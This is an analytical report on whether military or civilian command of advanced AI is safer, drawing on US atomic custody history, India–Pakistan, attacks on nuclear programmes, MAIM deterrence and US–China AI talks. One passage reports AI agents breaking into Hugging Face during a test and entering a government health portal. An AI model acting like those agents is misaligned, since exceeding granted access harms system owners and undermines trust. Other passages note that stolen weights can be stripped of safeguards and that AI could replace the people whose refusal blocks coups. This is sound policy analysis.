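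The act put five civilians, supervised by a joint committee of Congress, in charge of the laboratories, factories and weapons. An officer had to head the division that dealt with military uses. The scientists had won civilian control but not the openness they wanted. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, late changes to the bill added heavy punishments for passing on atomic secrets.

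### Who held the bombs

Early atomic bombs had a removable nuclear core, and trained teams had to assemble each weapon before use. Whoever held the cores could therefore stop anyone else from using the bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the civilian Atomic Energy Commission custody and allowed the president to order it to deliver weapons to the armed forces. The act did not specify who could order an attack. As late as May 1948, Secretary of the Army Kenneth Royall asked whether the Joint Chiefs could use atomic bombs on their own initiative.

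James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, formally asked Truman for custody of the bomb on 21 July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. According to his note of the meeting, published as the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), his two main reasons were that the people who would deliver the bomb should be familiar with it and that one organisation should have full authority over it. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, answered that the bomb was more than another weapon because its use would have wide diplomatic consequences. In Lilienthal's account, the National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948), Royall complained that it made no sense to spend 98 per cent of atomic funds on weapons if the country was not going to use them. Royall and Forrestal were both civilians, which is further evidence that a department's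 civilian leaders can take up its officers' demands.

Truman refused two days later. The previous week he had told Forrestal that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb, according to Wainstein's 1975 study, *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*. He also told Forrestal that the coming election had affected his decision and that they might discuss it again afterwards. His budget director, James Webb, disliked the idea of giving the bomb to "competing, jealous, insubordinate Services". In September the National Security Council adopted a paper that reserved the decision on use to the president. In November 1950 the White House claimed that the law required this, although no statute did. The rule was Truman's own policy, and the civilian commission made it easy to enforce because his officers had no complete bombs.

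Wainstein's figures show how custody changed. The last column is calculated from them.

| Year | Weapons held by the civilian commission | Weapons held by the armed forces | Armed forces' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| 1949 | 169 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

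The Atomic Energy Commission gradually handed its weapons over to the armed forces, starting with bombs without cores. After the Korean War broke out in June 1950, President Truman let the Air Force and Navy keep these in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. On 6 April 1951 he approved the transfer of nine complete bombs, which went to Guam. President Eisenhower allowed much larger transfers from June 1953, and in early 1959 he gave the armed forces all the weapons at their operational bases. The commission handed over its remaining finished weapons in 1967.

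Even before the large transfers, civilian custody depended heavily on soldiers. The US Department of Defense reports that by 1950 one storage site had 11 commission employees and about 500 military staff, who guarded, inspected and maintained the bombs. For a time after 1956, officers held the commission's most powerful weapons at military bases as its agents, so the weapons formally remained in civilian custody. A civilian AI agency could lose control in a similar way if it relied on the Pentagon for guards, data centres and technicians.

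The main reason for the transfers was speed. Once the Soviet Union could attack American cities with little warning, the armed forces argued that they could not wait for civilians to hand over the bombs, and a practice alert in June 1955 revealed serious delays. Newer bombs also had sealed cores, which could not be stored separately. Neither change required a president to lose faith in civilian control, and both happened within 15 years of the act.

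### Delegated authority and electronic locks

Eisenhower gave some commanders limited custody of nuclear weapons and limited permission to use them. In May 1957 he approved guidelines for using the weapons in an emergency without his direct order. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) published the detailed instructions that followed. The heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic were among those who could respond with nuclear weapons to a major attack, even a conventional one, if there was no time or means to reach the president. For example, if Soviet tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war without the president's order.

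Eisenhower knew this was risky, so he repeatedly tightened the wording to keep anyone from assuming the authority by accident or on false information, and he wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions. Burr notes that Eisenhower trusted these officers not to exceed their instructions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, the documents suggest that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement. For years, then, officers had secret permission to act alone despite the president's exclusive authority.

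Electronic locks restored some central control. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code. Members of Congress who visited NATO bases had complained that American custody of weapons there was merely technical, as a hearing transcript held by the National Security Archive shows. In the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those for American forces. However, a lock provides little control if its code is handled badly. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, later claimed that the Air Force had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to a row of zeros to avoid delays, which the Air Force denied.

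### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test of August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission had to decide whether to recommend an urgent effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Its General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers, chaired by Oppenheimer, met at the end of October, and all eight members present advised against the effort. Six of them wrote that such a bomb might become a weapon of genocide. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it evil in any light and proposed that the United States invite other countries to join it in promising not to build one.

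The five commissioners voted three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb, with Lilienthal in the majority. The Joint Chiefs wanted the United States to pursue it, and so did influential civilians, including the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, the commissioner Lewis Strauss, and Senator McMahon, who had written the bill for civilian control. On 31 January 1950 Truman met Lilienthal, the secretary of state and the secretary of defense for a few minutes. He asked whether the Soviet Union could build the weapon. When they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice and would go ahead.

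The civilian commission then carried out Truman's decision, which most of its members had opposed. It tested a thermonuclear device in November 1952, and the following August the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some thermonuclear fuel. Truman had based his decision on what the Soviet Union could do, so he would probably have given a military laboratory the same order. But civilian command did give opponents a better chance to be heard. A committee of independent scientists could send the president written moral and diplomatic objections, and a majority of the commissioners supported them. Opponents still had only limited protection. In 1954 the commission, by then under Strauss, revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges.

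### Did civilian command make war less likely?

Civilian custody reduced the danger that an officer would launch an atomic attack without permission. Between 1947 and early 1951, any officer who wanted to do so would first have had to get the bomb from the commission. This was also when some senior officers were most interested in striking first. After the atomic tests at Bikini in 1946, General Curtis LeMay suggested that the United States might need to redefine aggression and be ready to attack to prevent a greater Pearl Harbor. But nobody is known to have tried to use a bomb without permission, before or after the transfers, so the benefit may have been small.

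Wainstein partly blames tight civilian control for how little the armed forces knew about their main weapon, though Groves's secrecy had started the problem. In April 1947 Truman was shocked to learn that the country had only about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, and no competent teams to assemble them. If the Soviet Union had known how unprepared the Americans were, the bomb might have deterred it less. The Soviet Union did not attack, so this danger is as speculative as that of a rogue officer.

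Civilian control did little to limit the number of weapons. The civilians who ran the laboratories had no part in deciding how many the country needed, so they were largely suppliers. In 1949 Lilienthal thought the military's demand for many more bombs lacked supporting evidence, but he had no say in the war plans that produced it. Congress backed expansion after the Soviet test, and the commission built the factories. In the later 1950s General James Gavin told Congress that the Army alone needed 151,000 nuclear weapons.

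Nobody can observe what would have happened if the May-Johnson bill had passed, though the same presidents would also have faced the same Soviet Union. The most defensible conclusion is that who ran the research mattered less than who could authorise an attack, and that civilian custody helped mainly by keeping that decision with the president while the rules were still unclear.

### India's scientists and Pakistan's army

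India and Pakistan had nuclear programmes aimed at each other. Civilian scientists led India's from the beginning. The physicist Homi Bhabha, who headed the Department of Atomic Energy from 1954, reported directly to the prime minister. Indira Gandhi decided on India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, with a handful of scientists and advisers. The armed forces had little part in that decision, and little part in nuclear policy until after the tests of May 1998.

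Pakistan's programme also began under a civilian, President Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, in 1972. General Zia-ul-Haq overthrew him in 1977, and the army kept control of the programme after civilian governments returned in 1988. Benazir Bhutto, who was prime minister in the late 1980s, complained that officers kept information about the programme from her. Military control did not keep the technology secure. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran the uranium enrichment laboratory, supplied equipment or designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea. How much the army knew is still disputed.

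In early 1999, less than a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers secretly occupied mountain positions near the town of Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. General Pervez Musharraf, the army chief, planned the operation with a few other generals. He later said that Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif had approved it, while Sharif said that the army had misled him. India recaptured most of the positions by late July, and the fighting probably killed more than 1,000 soldiers in total. Bruce Riedel, an adviser to President Clinton, wrote that American intelligence had seen signs that Pakistan was preparing nuclear missiles, and that Sharif seemed surprised when Clinton mentioned it. Musharraf denied any such preparations.

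Kargil fits Sagan's view that officers are more willing than civilians to take such risks. Musharraf and his colleagues seem to have expected nuclear weapons to stop India from widening the war, and no well-informed civilian could question the plan. But Musharraf could start the war because he commanded soldiers and could act without proper supervision. His army's control of nuclear research was another result of its political power and probably did not cause the war.

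The two countries differed in many other ways. Pakistan was smaller and weaker, had lost half its population when Bangladesh became independent in 1971, and wanted to change the division of Kashmir, which India mostly wanted to keep. The Pakistani army had already sent infiltrators into Kashmir in 1965, before Pakistan had a nuclear weapons programme. India did not always wait for Pakistan to move first, either. Its troops occupied the disputed Siachen Glacier in 1984, and in May 2025 it fired missiles into Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir.

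India's scientists also pressed for more weapons tests in the 1990s, as Teller had pressed for the hydrogen bomb. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that an army without civilian supervision is dangerous in a nuclear crisis, but it gives little support to the idea that civilian researchers restrain an arms race.

### Where AI departs from the atomic case

In 1947 the civilian commission took over laboratories, factories and bombs that the state already controlled. Private companies created today's leading AI models, so a defence ministry would have to take them from shareholders and from staff who never agreed to work for an army. The atomic transfer also went in the opposite direction, from soldiers to civilians, at the end of a war, so it is weak evidence of how an industry would react if the Pentagon took over in peacetime.

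Commercial use makes the separation harder for AI. If Royall's figure was right, almost all American atomic spending in 1948 went to weapons. Congress could make the government the only owner of nuclear fuel without disrupting an existing business. Companies, hospitals and schools now use the same AI models that armed forces want. A ministry that took custody of a model would have to cut off these customers or let them keep using a system it considered a weapon.

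An even larger difference is that AI models can be copied. Each bomb needed scarce uranium or plutonium from enormous factories, so officials could count the weapons and lock up their cores. Fuchs could give the Soviet Union a design, but the Soviets still had to mine uranium and build reactors. A thief who copies a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. The owner may not notice the theft, and the thief can often remove the model's safeguards with further training. Copied weights do not yet have a working equivalent of the permissive action link, which prevents a bomb from being armed without a code.

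In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) considers the limits of the nuclear analogy for command and safety but finds one useful similarity. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can alone make a decision that might eventually harm millions of people. Both arrangements worry the public, and members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. Truman's history is another reason for caution about copying the nuclear model. He kept the decision for himself to restrain officers, but the arrangement does not similarly restrain a reckless president.

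Gibbons argues that harm from AI usually comes after release, when other people misuse a model, perhaps to design a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Governments have never offered nuclear weapons to the public, so the Atomic Energy Commission never had to make this kind of release decision, and nuclear history provides no rules for it. This difference also weakens the case for a single authority over use. A president can reserve the right to launch a missile because a launch is a rare and distinct event, but a released AI model may answer millions of requests a day. Control over AI would have to begin earlier, with decisions about which models to train and who gets access to them.

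## Would military command make a rival more likely to attack an AI project?

Military command could provoke an attack by convincing a rival government that the project was a weapon, but it could also deter one, because armed forces can defend a site and threaten to retaliate. No government is known to have bombed another country to stop its AI research, so the evidence is indirect. Governments that attacked nuclear programmes seem to have cared mainly about who ruled the country and how soon it could have a bomb, and less about who ran the laboratories.

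### Preventive attack as a commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fail. A state that is growing stronger may offer its rival a fair share now, but nothing prevents it from demanding more later. The rival knows this and may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that this danger depends on the size and speed of the shift in power. The growing state can make up for a slow shift with concessions, but no concession may be enough if the shift is large and sudden compared with the losses a war would cause.

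An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to AI. One state owns an AI project, and a rival is deciding whether to attack it. They are competing for a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow, and a war today would settle who gets both. The rival would win with probability 0.6, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.1 whether it won or lost. Attacking is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1, or 1.1.

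If the rival waits, the owner can offer it at most the whole of today's prize, which is worth 1. Tomorrow the rival will get 0.5 if the balance of power holds, and nothing if the AI project has made its owner dominant. Let *m* be the rival's estimate of the probability that the project brings dominance. Waiting is then worth at most 1 + 0.5(1 − *m*), or 1.5 − 0.5*m*. Attacking is worth 1.1, so the rival attacks if *m* is above 0.8.

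Peace is possible when *m* is below 0.8, but only if the owner gives the rival enough of today's prize. If *m* is 0.4, the rival expects only 0.3 tomorrow, so the owner must give up at least 0.8 of today's prize. When *m* is above 0.8, even all of today's prize is too little, because the owner cannot hand over tomorrow's share in advance.

The example assumes that both sides know the odds. Fearon's article also explains how wars start when governments hide or exaggerate their strength, as they are likely to do when research is secret. The example's 0.1 loss from war is also far too small for an open war between nuclear powers. If the loss were above 0.2, the rival would never attack, since waiting is worth at least 1 even when dominance is certain. The example fits sabotage better, if the rival thinks it can disable the project without starting a nuclear war.

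### How a change of command alters the calculation

Suppose China puts the chance of American dominance at 0.7 while private companies do the research, and then the Pentagon takes over. Chinese officials might conclude that the Americans have seen something remarkable and that officers will quickly turn it into weapons. If they raise their estimate to 0.85, above their threshold for attacking, they attack.

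But the Pentagon could also bring guards, air defences and better protection against hackers. The table shows how small changes like these shift the threshold in the invented example.

| Change | The rival attacks if *m* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| Cost of attacking rises from 0.1 to 0.15 | 0.9 |
| Chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.55 | 1, so it never attacks |
| Rival expects a dominant owner to leave it 0.1 instead of nothing | 1, so it never attacks |

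With the higher cost, a rival that puts *m* at 0.85 stays at peace. In the last row, a rival that expects to keep even a little under American dominance has no reason to fight, so it matters whether Chinese leaders think a general would treat them worse than a civilian would.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), one contributor, Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND, describes three ways to avert an attack: making it likely to fail, threatening retaliation, and offering the rival something better than attacking. Military command would probably make an AI project better protected. It could also make threats of retaliation more believable, because an attack on an army site is plainly an attack on the state. When North Korean hackers wrecked the computers of Sony Pictures in 2014, the United States publicly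 blamed North Korea and imposed sanctions. A rival might be willing to accept a response that mild if it could sabotage an AI company. However, Mueller points out that hacking, sabotage and assassination can be hard to trace, which weakens threats of retaliation whoever owns the project.

Military command both helps and hinders bargaining. An American company cannot promise China that the US government will leave its technology alone. A project under the Pentagon has an owner that can negotiate inspections and be held to an agreement, but that owner would also have strong reasons to keep inspectors out.

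Private ownership reassures a rival only if the rival believes it will last. Suppose an AI project has a 0.9 chance of producing technology that would allow dominance, and that the state would use it to dominate but a company would leave the balance of power as it is. The rival's risk of being dominated is then 0.9 times the chance that the state seizes the company. A rival that thinks seizure is 50 per cent likely sees a risk of 0.45 and waits, while one that thinks it is 95 per cent likely sees a risk of about 0.86 and attacks, even though the company is still private. The Pentagon's demands for "any lawful use" and Emil Michael's threats against uncooperative companies give Chinese planners some reason to make the higher estimate.

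### Attacks on nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. They found that states were more likely to do either if the two had fought before, if their foreign policies were far apart, and if the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. The study did not test whether it mattered who ran the programme.

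The best-known attacks, including later ones, had varied results:

| Date | Attacker | Target | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943–44 | The Allies and Norwegian saboteurs | Heavy-water plant in Norway that supplied German research | Germany lost most of the heavy water but was already far from a bomb |
| 1980 and 1981 | Iran, then Israel | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Israel destroyed the reactor, and Iraq turned to secret uranium enrichment |
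| 1984–88 | Iraq | Unfinished reactors at Bushehr, Iran | Russia completed one of them more than 20 years later |
| 1991 | The United States and its allies | Nuclear sites in Iraq | Bombers missed many sites, which UN inspectors later found and dismantled |
| 2007 | Israel | Reactor at Al Kibar, Syria | Syria did not retaliate or rebuild it |
| 2025 | Israel and the United States | Enrichment plants and scientists in Iran | Iran kept its knowledge, and inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium |

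None of these targets was in a country that already had nuclear weapons. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1991, but it was already losing a war. This record is some reason to doubt that China or the United States would openly bomb the other's data centres. Covert attacks are more plausible. Around 2009 and 2010, the computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges without causing a war.

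Being labelled civilian did not protect Iraq's Osirak reactor from attack. It belonged to the country's atomic energy commission, and international inspectors visited it. Eight Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981 because Prime Minister Menachem Begin expected Saddam Hussein to use it to make plutonium for bombs. The attack may have increased the long-term danger. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the raid and started a secret one because of it.

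China's early nuclear programme was more military than Iraq's, and nobody attacked it. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, a senior army commander, oversaw the weapons work. American officials considered an attack in 1963 and 1964, and President Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. But a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the balance of power, and in September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that a rival pays more attention to what a programme would enable the other government to do than to the programme director's military rank.

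The American debate about Iran is better evidence that military involvement can matter. In 2007 US intelligence agencies reported that Iran had stopped designing nuclear weapons in 2003, though it was still enriching uranium. President George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that this limited his military options, because he could not explain attacking a country that had no active weapons programme. The distinction between civilian and weapons work therefore helped to restrain him, but it did not restrain Donald Trump. In March 2025 the agencies still believed that Iran was not building a bomb, and Trump publicly dismissed their view before ordering the bombing of three nuclear sites on 22 June.

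The 2025 attacks also show that force may delay a programme only briefly. Israel began the war on 13 June and says it killed at least 14 nuclear scientists. The Pentagon estimated afterwards that the attacks had set Iran's nuclear programme back one to two years, but inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war against Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In November Trump was still telling Xi Jinping that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

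An attack might delay an AI project even less. The developer could keep copies of a model's weights in several places, and data centres can be built quickly. Elon Musk's company xAI says it built the first part of its Colossus data centre in 122 days. A rival would gain more by striking during a long training run or destroying chips that the owner could not replace.

Protecting a project can also prompt a rival to attack sooner. Around 2012 Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, warned that Iran was moving its enrichment work into a mountain at Fordow and would soon reach a "zone of immunity" where Israeli bombs could not stop it. Israel did not attack then, but the same reasoning would apply to AI. Officials could announce a military takeover in a day, while the secure data centres that Harris and Harris describe would take years to build. During those years the project would alarm a rival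 more but be no better defended. A government that wanted to limit this danger would strengthen the companies' security first and transfer command to the military later, if at all.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using the threat of attack to promote stability. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a state would not try to dominate others with AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin by spying and secretly spoiling training runs, then launch cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling systems, and finally bomb data centres.

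Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that states are already in this position and should make it more stable. They recommend that governments state clearly how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres away from cities and make their projects more transparent. They also oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because China would notice it and would not accept permanent inferiority. Their argument, like that of *The Manhattan Trap*, however, applies to a company's project as much as to a military one.

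*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes MAIM as an analogue of mutually assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without suffering a devastating reply. Nuclear retaliation follows a visible attack, but under MAIM a government must act before the danger arrives, using intelligence about what is happening inside a laboratory. A false report might lead it to destroy a harmless project, and an incomplete one might lead it to wait too long. Each side in a nuclear crisis has good reason to wait, whereas a government that waited under MAIM might lose its only chance to stop the project.

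The example shows why supporters and critics of MAIM can both be partly right. A believable threat of sabotage might persuade the owner to give up its bid for dominance, which would lower *m*. But the tools that make the threat believable also lower the cost of attacking. If that cost falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the rival attacks whenever *m* is above 0.7 rather than 0.8. Military command could make both problems worse by hiding the research from outsiders and giving the owner's officers the means to sabotage others.

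*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects a world in which great powers enforce limits on AI by threatening to attack each other, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, put most of the emphasis on resilience. They want the United States to prepare for any outcome of the AI race by strengthening its AI industry and its defences against AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack in advance, and it can prepare without knowing whether the rival's project is under military command.

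### Would AI bring a decisive advantage?

If advanced AI cannot make its owner dominant, *m* is low and nobody has a good reason to attack. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, uses the history of war to argue for this view. Opponents adapt and avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a gamble that could have left the attacking army surrounded. An AI system might have found the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

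Weisiger also doubts that speed would be decisive. In Ukraine, each improvement in drones has led to new jamming equipment and nets, and armies destroy one another's equipment so fast that supply limits what any technology can achieve. He thinks AI could be most useful in cyber warfare, but even there it would have difficulty reaching computers that have no outside connection. A military victory would not guarantee a political one, as the United States learned in Iraq and Afghanistan.

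Nuclear weapons are the largest obstacle to dominance. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI will not let a state destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in a single strike. The attacker could not test such a complicated operation in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its systems from networks. A perfect defence against missiles would face similar problems. Fearon worries more that AI will help small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

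These are good reasons to think the real chance of dominance is well below 0.8. But Mueller stresses that whether a rival attacks preventively depends on what its leaders believe. Weisiger accepts this too, since he expects preventive war to be unlikely only if policymakers share his conclusions.

The most detailed study of the risk is *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (Burdette and Demelash, RAND, 2025), also titled *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It sets out the conditions that create pressure for preventive war and considers how they apply to AGI. According to a RAND summary reprinted in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty could make an attack more or less likely. Leaders who do not know what AGI will do may fear the worst, or they may decline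 to risk a war over a danger that is unclear and perhaps distant. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark points out in his newsletter, Import AI, that if belief in powerful AI makes an attack more likely, explaining the technology to policymakers could increase the danger.

Leaders' beliefs can change quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing in spring 2026 because of its skill at breaking into computer systems. They responded by discussing an emergency channel. This one case is mildly encouraging, but Mythos was a private company's product, and the company had held it back. Officials might have reacted differently to a similar model from a secret Pentagon laboratory.

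### The security dilemma in AI

A state may arm itself only for defence and still frighten its neighbours, who arm in turn. Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that this problem is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart, because a model that finds flaws in software can help an owner repair them or a spy exploit them, and a hospital or an army can use the same chips.

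Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think this makes ordinary arms control almost impossible, because inspectors would have to examine a country's military and commercial secrets together. They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" and agree on features, such as special hardware or watermarks, that would distinguish military systems from civilian ones.

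Their argument is one reason to favour a separate military project. If the Pentagon did its AI research in its own buildings on its own chips, a rival could tell which facilities posed a military threat, which is difficult while the Pentagon relies on commercial models. But this benefit would disappear if the Pentagon took over the whole industry, as a national project might require.

Secrecy could also prolong the most dangerous period. Kreps argues that the main threat is a long period when governments do not know how far their rivals have progressed, and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies that speed makes developers careless about safety. A secret military race would be the worst arrangement on both accounts, because it could combine haste with ignorance of the rival's progress.

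### How the two governments see each other

American and Chinese officials each tend to see the other side's precautions as attempts to gain an advantage. When the American delegation raised the danger of runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegates dismissed it as largely theoretical and turned to American export controls, four attendees told the Los Angeles Times. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the paper that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a technology as a trap. Even so, Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

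Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remarks in November 2026 are a clear example of the security dilemma. He said American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chinese leaders can easily see the same lead, and the chip controls that protect it, as an attempt to keep China weak. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi has said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

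In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argues that Americans have misunderstood China's AI plans. He finds little evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build a superintelligence that would give it a decisive advantage. Its plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy. He thinks American companies and officials claim there is a race partly because this helps them oppose regulation and win government support. China could respond to an American race by starting its own, which would make the claim true.

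China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, since its main targets are for spreading AI through industry and daily life. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has made AGI his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. China's armed forces also want AI to speed up their decisions, as Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. And a secret project would not appear in public plans. The claim is therefore well supported for government policy up to 2025, but less so for companies' ambitions.

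If he is right, American military command could do particular harm. Chinese leaders who regard superintelligence as speculation have no reason to attack over it. A Pentagon takeover of OpenAI or Google would be strong evidence that the American government takes superintelligence seriously, and could raise their estimate of *m* from a very low level. If Chinese leaders already expect a decisive breakthrough, they would learn much less from the takeover.

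### The incident channel

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The United States calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said the governments were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

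Civilians lead both sides of the US-China dialogue on AI. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led a first session in September, and officials used the existing trade talks to prepare the next one, set for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

The United States and China have not publicly defined an incident for their planned AI incident channel. In October, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that Chinese negotiators wanted to settle what counts as a major risk, which events each side must report and how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to report one. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into websites or other computer systems in either country.

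Agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, in an article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, warned that if agents reached sensitive Chinese systems, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that the intrusion was not deliberate. Military command would make this harder. China might believe that a company had lost control of a product, but an intrusion by an agent from a Pentagon laboratory would look like a Pentagon operation.

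If a private company runs the project, its government may not hear about an accident and so could not warn a rival. Triolo thinks both countries would have to make their companies report serious incidents before they could warn each other. Clayton's Super Intelligence Force was still considering such a rule in October. A military project would report to the government automatically, but its commanders might want to keep an embarrassing accident secret from China.

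According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this. The understanding covers the use of AI in war, so it does not limit research or prohibit attacks on a rival's laboratories.

Armed forces have their own channels for talking to each other. American and Chinese officers held talks on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and on safety at sea in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). If officers ran both countries' AI projects, they could add AI to these meetings. But military channels often close when relations are worst. China cancelled several in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and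 they did not fully reopen until after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. The AI dialogue is also vulnerable because it depends on the trade talks, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

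## Would military command make a coup or an illegal seizure of power more likely?

Military command of advanced AI would probably make an illegal seizure of power easier for officers or a head of government, but harder for an AI company's executives. Coups are very rare in rich democracies, largely because a plotter needs help from many soldiers and officials who would refuse. If AI systems could do the work of those soldiers and officials, their refusal would matter less. No system can yet replace an army, so the evidence comes from past coups and from arguments about what more capable AI would change.

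### How coups succeed

Few plotters command enough troops to defeat the rest of the army. The political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed people who had taken part in coups in Ghana, and his book *Seizing Power* (2014) describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer's best choice depends on what the others do. Officers join the side they expect to win, according to a review of the book in War on the Rocks. Plotters therefore try to convince commanders that most of the army has already joined them. Australian Outlook reports that Singh calls this "making a fact" and that coups by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. A general has more troops than a captain, and other commanders are more likely to believe what he tells them about the rest of the army.

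Communication matters during a coup, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, because people cannot easily tell who is winning and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. In Spain on 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 civil guards took the parliament hostage, and a general in Valencia sent tanks into the streets. King Juan Carlos telephoned the regional commanders and then appeared on television in uniform to say he opposed the coup. Once the commanders knew the others would stay loyal, the plotters had little chance, and Tejero surrendered the next day.

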